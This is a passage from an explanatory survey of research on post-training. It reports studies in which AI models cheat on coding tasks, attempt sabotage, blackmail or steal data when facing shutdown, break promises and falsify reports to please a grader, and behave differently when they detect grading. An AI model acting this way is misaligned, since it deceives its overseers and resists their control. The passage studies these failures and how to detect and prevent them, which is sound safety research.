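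Imitation can also make a model more capable. In 2025, the developers of DeepSeek R1 fine-tuned smaller open models on the examples they had prepared for R1. The small models became far better at mathematics without any reinforcement learning of their own. Many of the examples contained long worked solutions, so models that copied them learned a method as well as a style.

Imitation can also pass on a teacher's faults. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. It had three traits that other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a tendency to choose blackmail in a contrived test. Removing training examples that showed unwanted traits worked surprisingly poorly. The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher model that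 had written the examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed both faults, while deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the remaining examples carry the traits. Their work is an informal research update, but it shows that a developer can't assume a model will imitate only its teacher's tone and layout.

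### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Safety training can be shallow, mainly changing the first few tokens of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions, token by token, and found most of the difference there. If a response to a harmful request already began with a few words of compliance, the safety-trained models often continued to comply. Pretrained models usually refused if the response already began with the opening words of a refusal.

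As a simplified example, suppose a model starts to refuse a harmful request 5% of the time and completes 98% of the refusals it starts. A demonstration of a refusal then has a loss of −log 0.05, or 3.0, on the opening and −log 0.98, or 0.02, on the rest. Almost all the loss comes from the opening, so training mainly changes how the response starts. Raising the 5% to 99% brings the refusal rate to 97%, but the model has had almost no training in stopping once it has started to comply.

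Qi and colleagues addressed this by adding training examples that begin to comply and then refuse, which made the models much better at recovering from a bad opening. Limiting how far later fine-tuning could change the first few tokens also helped preserve refusals. A more recent result suggests that trained behaviour need not be so shallow, since the personas that Maiya and colleagues trained mostly persisted after an opening reply in a different style.

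### Good behaviour in chat but not in longer tasks

A model can give entirely safe responses to one kind of prompt and unsafe responses to another. The most direct evidence about preference training comes from MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about reward hacking and trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses in training. As they expected, the model learned to cheat on the tasks. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent.

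The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled chat, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions. Using more varied RLHF prompts reduced the misalignment, as did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there also helped, because it stopped the cheating from leading to other kinds of misbehaviour.

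This test was severe because the researchers set out to produce cheating before they tried to correct it. Even so, a developer who looked only at the chat results would have concluded that RLHF had worked. Comparisons of chat responses evidently can't replace comparisons of an agent's work.

### Reversing a model's beliefs about its grader

The chat-only improvement could mean that the model learned good behaviour for conversations, or that it learned what graders of conversations reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect the second possibility. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes that grader rewards. The definition covers models that want approval for its own sake or for a further purpose, such as avoiding modification,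 but not models that have merely acquired habits that happen to score well.

To test whether trained behaviour holds beyond the examples, researchers change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which teaches a claim through text that resembles pretraining data. If the grader's preference were stated in the prompt, a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

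First, the researchers describe an invented world in which, for instance, OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers one style of Python. A language model turns the description into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers fine-tune the model under study to predict this text. The documents describe what the grader prefers but never how AI models respond, so the model can't just copy behaviour from them.

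Early attempts that taught only the grader's preference gave ambiguous results. A model that adopts the grader's style might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like the same style. The researchers therefore taught two opposite preferences at once. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. If p₁ is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy and p₂ the rate in the second, the measure is

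gap = log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − log[p₂/(1 − p₂)].

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. Log-odds make rates near 0% or 100% easier to compare with rates in the middle.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On the other three sets of coding tasks, it did so for all but the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and the researchers think they trained the user-pleasing version less thoroughly than the others.

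### How o3 changed during training

They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training) of OpenAI's o3, none of which had received safety training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, so the results bear on preference training only by analogy. Both kinds of training reward a model for high scores from a grader, but coding tasks often give clear clues about what earns a reward, such as tests that must pass, whereas a labeller's tastes are harder to infer.

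The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding style features, six pairs of authorities and both directions. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law about code. The average tendency to side with the grader across 14 sets of coding tasks rose during training, whichever authority opposed it. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

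Coding style has no moral importance, so the researchers ran a second experiment about honesty. In this task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it can complete the work only by breaking the promise. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished. The copies broke the promise at these rates, each based on about 300 attempts:

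| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint therefore followed the grader against the leadership in both conditions. Its gap was 4.2 in log-odds, compared with 0.75 for the early checkpoint. It often stated this choice in its written reasoning. In a second honesty task, about falsifying reports, the gap was also small early in training and large late in training.

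The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so they didn't make it less honest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, perhaps because they all discuss honesty and so bring it to the model's attention. This general effect can't explain the gap between the two conditions, which is the evidence for reward-seeking.

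Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the rise, such as later checkpoints absorbing documents better, or thinking for longer and so remembering them more often, and found none adequate. The gaps between the other authorities changed little, which supports this conclusion, since better absorption should have widened those gaps too. However, the rise was clear on only two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

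The researchers also tested two models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the original and 15 for the version trained to cheat. The documents never mentioned the particular ways these models cheated, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than a few tricks.

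All the o3 evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also needed many rounds of adjustment before it gave reliable results, and the researchers warn that a null result could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents and settings were poorly chosen. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, attempted a replication using the openly released checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 went through preference training before that stage, one of many differences from the o3 run. It is therefore hard to tell whether the increase isn't universal or the method missed it.

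### Traits that spread without a reward of their own

If several motives produce the same rewarded responses, reward alone can't determine which one the model learns. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research group, compare the outcome to Bayesian updating. In their model, a pattern of thinking becomes likely after training if it was likely beforehand and leads to behaviour that training reinforces.

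Suppose a habit of doing what developers intend starts with odds of 99 to 1 over a habit of pleasing the grader. If the grader is always right, both habits earn the same reward and the odds don't change. But if occasional grading mistakes multiply the odds of the grader-pleasing habit by 1.1 in each round of training, the two habits are equally likely after about 48 rounds. These numbers are invented, and real models don't contain two neatly separate habits, but the example shows why a small flaw in grading matters more the longer training runs, and why training with a perfect grader wouldn't remove a grader-pleasing habit that was already there.

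A trait can also spread because it tends to accompany something that training rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes under selection. The equation's main term is the covariance between the trait and success, which has the same form as Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy. The paper's first experiment uses a simple policy that assigns probabilities to a short list of actions. The reward depends only on an action's quality, but the experimenters vary how strongly an unrewarded trait correlates with quality. As the equation predicts, a trait becomes more common when it accompanies good actions and rarer when it accompanies bad ones.

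Training on learned preferences should also make a trait more common if it tends to accompany the one labellers prefer. Suppose labellers care only about accuracy, 40% of a model's responses are accurate, and 70% of the accurate responses but only 30% of the others have a formal tone. At the start, 46% of all responses are formal. If accuracy adds one point to the score and β is 1, the optimal policy gives accurate responses 64% of the time and formal ones 56% of the time. With very strong optimisation, nearly all responses are accurate, so the share of formal ones approaches 70%.

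Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general account called trait selection decomposition. It expresses the training pressures that change a trait as measurable quantities, so researchers can test arguments about why unwanted traits spread. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

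Training on more kinds of task may favour a general habit of working out what the grader wants over habits useful for only one kind. If 100,000 training updates are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a habit useful for only one kind is reinforced by 10,000 of them. With a thousand kinds, it is reinforced by only 100. The general habit can be reinforced by all 100,000 in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very unlikely at the start.

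But trying to do what the user and developer intend is a general strategy too, just as reward-seeking is. Varied training favours both equally over narrow habits, so which one the model learns depends on how often graders reward something other than what was intended. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied RLHF improved their model's behaviour, but a skilled reward-seeker could also have passed the tests they used to measure the improvement. Variety is a good way to prevent a model from learning only the form of an answer, but preventing it from learning what the grader likes may also require more accurate grading.

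### Good behaviour that transfers

Most of these results concern unwanted behaviour, but wanted behaviour can spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with reinforcement learning on data that included a small share of realistic situations calling for truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (accepting correction). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and health conversations.

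Tests of transfer between subjects are more informative than the total. Training on health situations alone improved results on reward hacking and deception, and training without any health or science data improved results on health. A model that had learned only the form of a good medical answer would have been unlikely to improve on a test of cheating. The trained model was also more resistant to hostile prompts and to later fine-tuning on harmful data, but remained just as easy to steer towards helpful ends.

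These results make it unlikely that the model only learned to copy its training examples, but it could still have learned to please graders. A model that had become better at recognising what safety graders reward could improve on many safety benchmarks at once. The resistance to harmful fine-tuning is harder to explain this way, but researchers would have to vary the model's beliefs about its grader to test this.

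Reward-seeking may also be limited to tasks that appear to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study at Anthropic by Richard Qi and colleagues, who deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks. On alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmark or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It misbehaved on such requests only if the prompt included a statement that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

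This is good news for ordinary users, provided ordinary use doesn't look like a graded task. It also conflicts with the broad misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues saw. The blog post suggests that a model may not come to see itself as a villain if it has an innocent reason for cheating, such as passing its training. That would fit MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that telling the model cheating was acceptable stopped the wider harm. But the two studies started from different models, and the blog post's explanation is still a guess.

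The same post reports a theory by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist that quick habits learned in training spread more widely than elaborate plans do. For example, a clickbait style that labellers may once have rewarded turns up everywhere, even after a user objects to it, while a complicated scheme to pass a benchmark has no use outside that benchmark. If this is right, the most persistent side effects of preference training would be habits of style and reflex, which are annoying but easy to observe. The evidence is mainly one person's experience of using two models.

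### Teaching the reasons before the examples

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* reports that a team led by Chloe Li in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested whether learning the reasons for rules helps a model in new situations. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the team trained models on synthetic memos, reports and case studies that discussed a behaviour specification and explained the values behind it. They call this stage model spec midtraining.

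In the clearest demonstration, the team trained two copies of a model on documents explaining an assistant's cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other's attributed them to affordability. The team then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples of the assistant expressing these preferences, such as choosing cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. Afterwards, the first copy favoured pro-American positions on policy, and the second favoured accessible products in other areas, such as art and fashion. Because the fine-tuning examples were the same, the explanations must have caused the difference.

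This result helps explain why approved examples can fail to determine what a model learns. A few preferences about cheese fit many possible values, and the models learned from the documents which value to infer. The documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, because including both in the same training data was not enough.

The main safety test put AI agents in situations where they were about to be shut down and could respond with blackmail, spying or theft of data. The rates of harmful behaviour were:

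| Model | Starting rate | With model spec midtraining | With deliberative alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 5% | 48% |

Deliberative alignment is an OpenAI method that teaches a model to reason about a written specification before it answers. The new method needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to get comparable results.

Li's team also compared kinds of specification. Rules with explanations generalised better than rules alone. Models given only rules sometimes reinterpreted them to excuse harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that the rules forbade. Concrete guidance also worked better than broad principles such as behaving like an ethical human.

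Li's team studied only one kind of misalignment and did not apply reinforcement learning afterwards. That omission matters because the o3 experiment used a very similar technique, giving a model documents that described what its developers wanted, and the late checkpoint still followed the grader when the grader conflicted with those wishes. However, Højmark and colleagues added their documents after reinforcement learning, while Li's team added theirs before fine-tuning. To see whether the values survive, someone would have to follow Li's procedure with a long stretch of reinforcement learning using an imperfect grader. There is also no direct comparison between teaching reasons and OpenAI's practice-based training on beneficial traits.

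### Tests that separate form, intention and grader

Ordinary test scores can't separate the three kinds of learning if the test resembles the training data. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that a model's normal performance score can stay the same or even improve while a hidden shortcut becomes more common. Some of the shortcuts also became harder to remove once a model had learned them. A useful test has to create a situation in which form, intention and the grader's wishes lead to different behaviour:

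| Change to the situation | Policy that learned the form | Policy that learned the intended behaviour | Policy that learned to please its grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual wording no longer suits the task | Keeps the wording | Adapts | Adapts if it expects the grader to notice |
| The task moves from chat to a long piece of agentic work | May fail | Still behaves well | Behaves well if it expects a good score for it |
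| Documents reverse its beliefs about the grader | Little change | Little change | Changes sides |
| Signs of grading disappear | Little change | Little change | May stop behaving well |

For the business plan, the first test would mix sound plans with flawed ones that look equally polished. Developers should count needless criticisms as well as missed mistakes, because an assistant that criticised everything would miss no mistakes. The second test could ask the assistant to revise a company's budget over several hours, with an error in a file that it has to open on its own.

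Removing signs of grading is hard. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that better models more easily spot artificial data and obstacles that look designed for a test. It also reports that, surprisingly, models that often reason about tests and graders respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases. What they thought the test was about helped to explain the difference. Neither a poor nor a good test result therefore guarantees similar behaviour elsewhere. Models that scored higher on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking them.

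To reliably distinguish a 5% rate of bad behaviour from a 10% rate, a developer needs about 430 attempts in each condition. Comparing rates of rarer failures takes many more, and real use may be the only source of that many varied cases.

The belief-reversal test would be especially useful for preference training, because the o3 results apply to it only by analogy. A developer could save checkpoints throughout RLHF, then teach one copy of each that labellers reward agreement while the company wants candour, and teach another copy the reverse. If the difference in behaviour between the copies grew during training, that would be direct evidence that preference training had made the policy follow its graders. Running the same test on DPO checkpoints would show whether the effect requires a separate reward model. The developer should also test a model deliberately trained to please labellers,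 because a null result is meaningful only if the test can detect such a model. Every copy should be checked for whether it can recall the documents while doing the task, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes could answer questions about a claim they had learned but failed to use it in their work.
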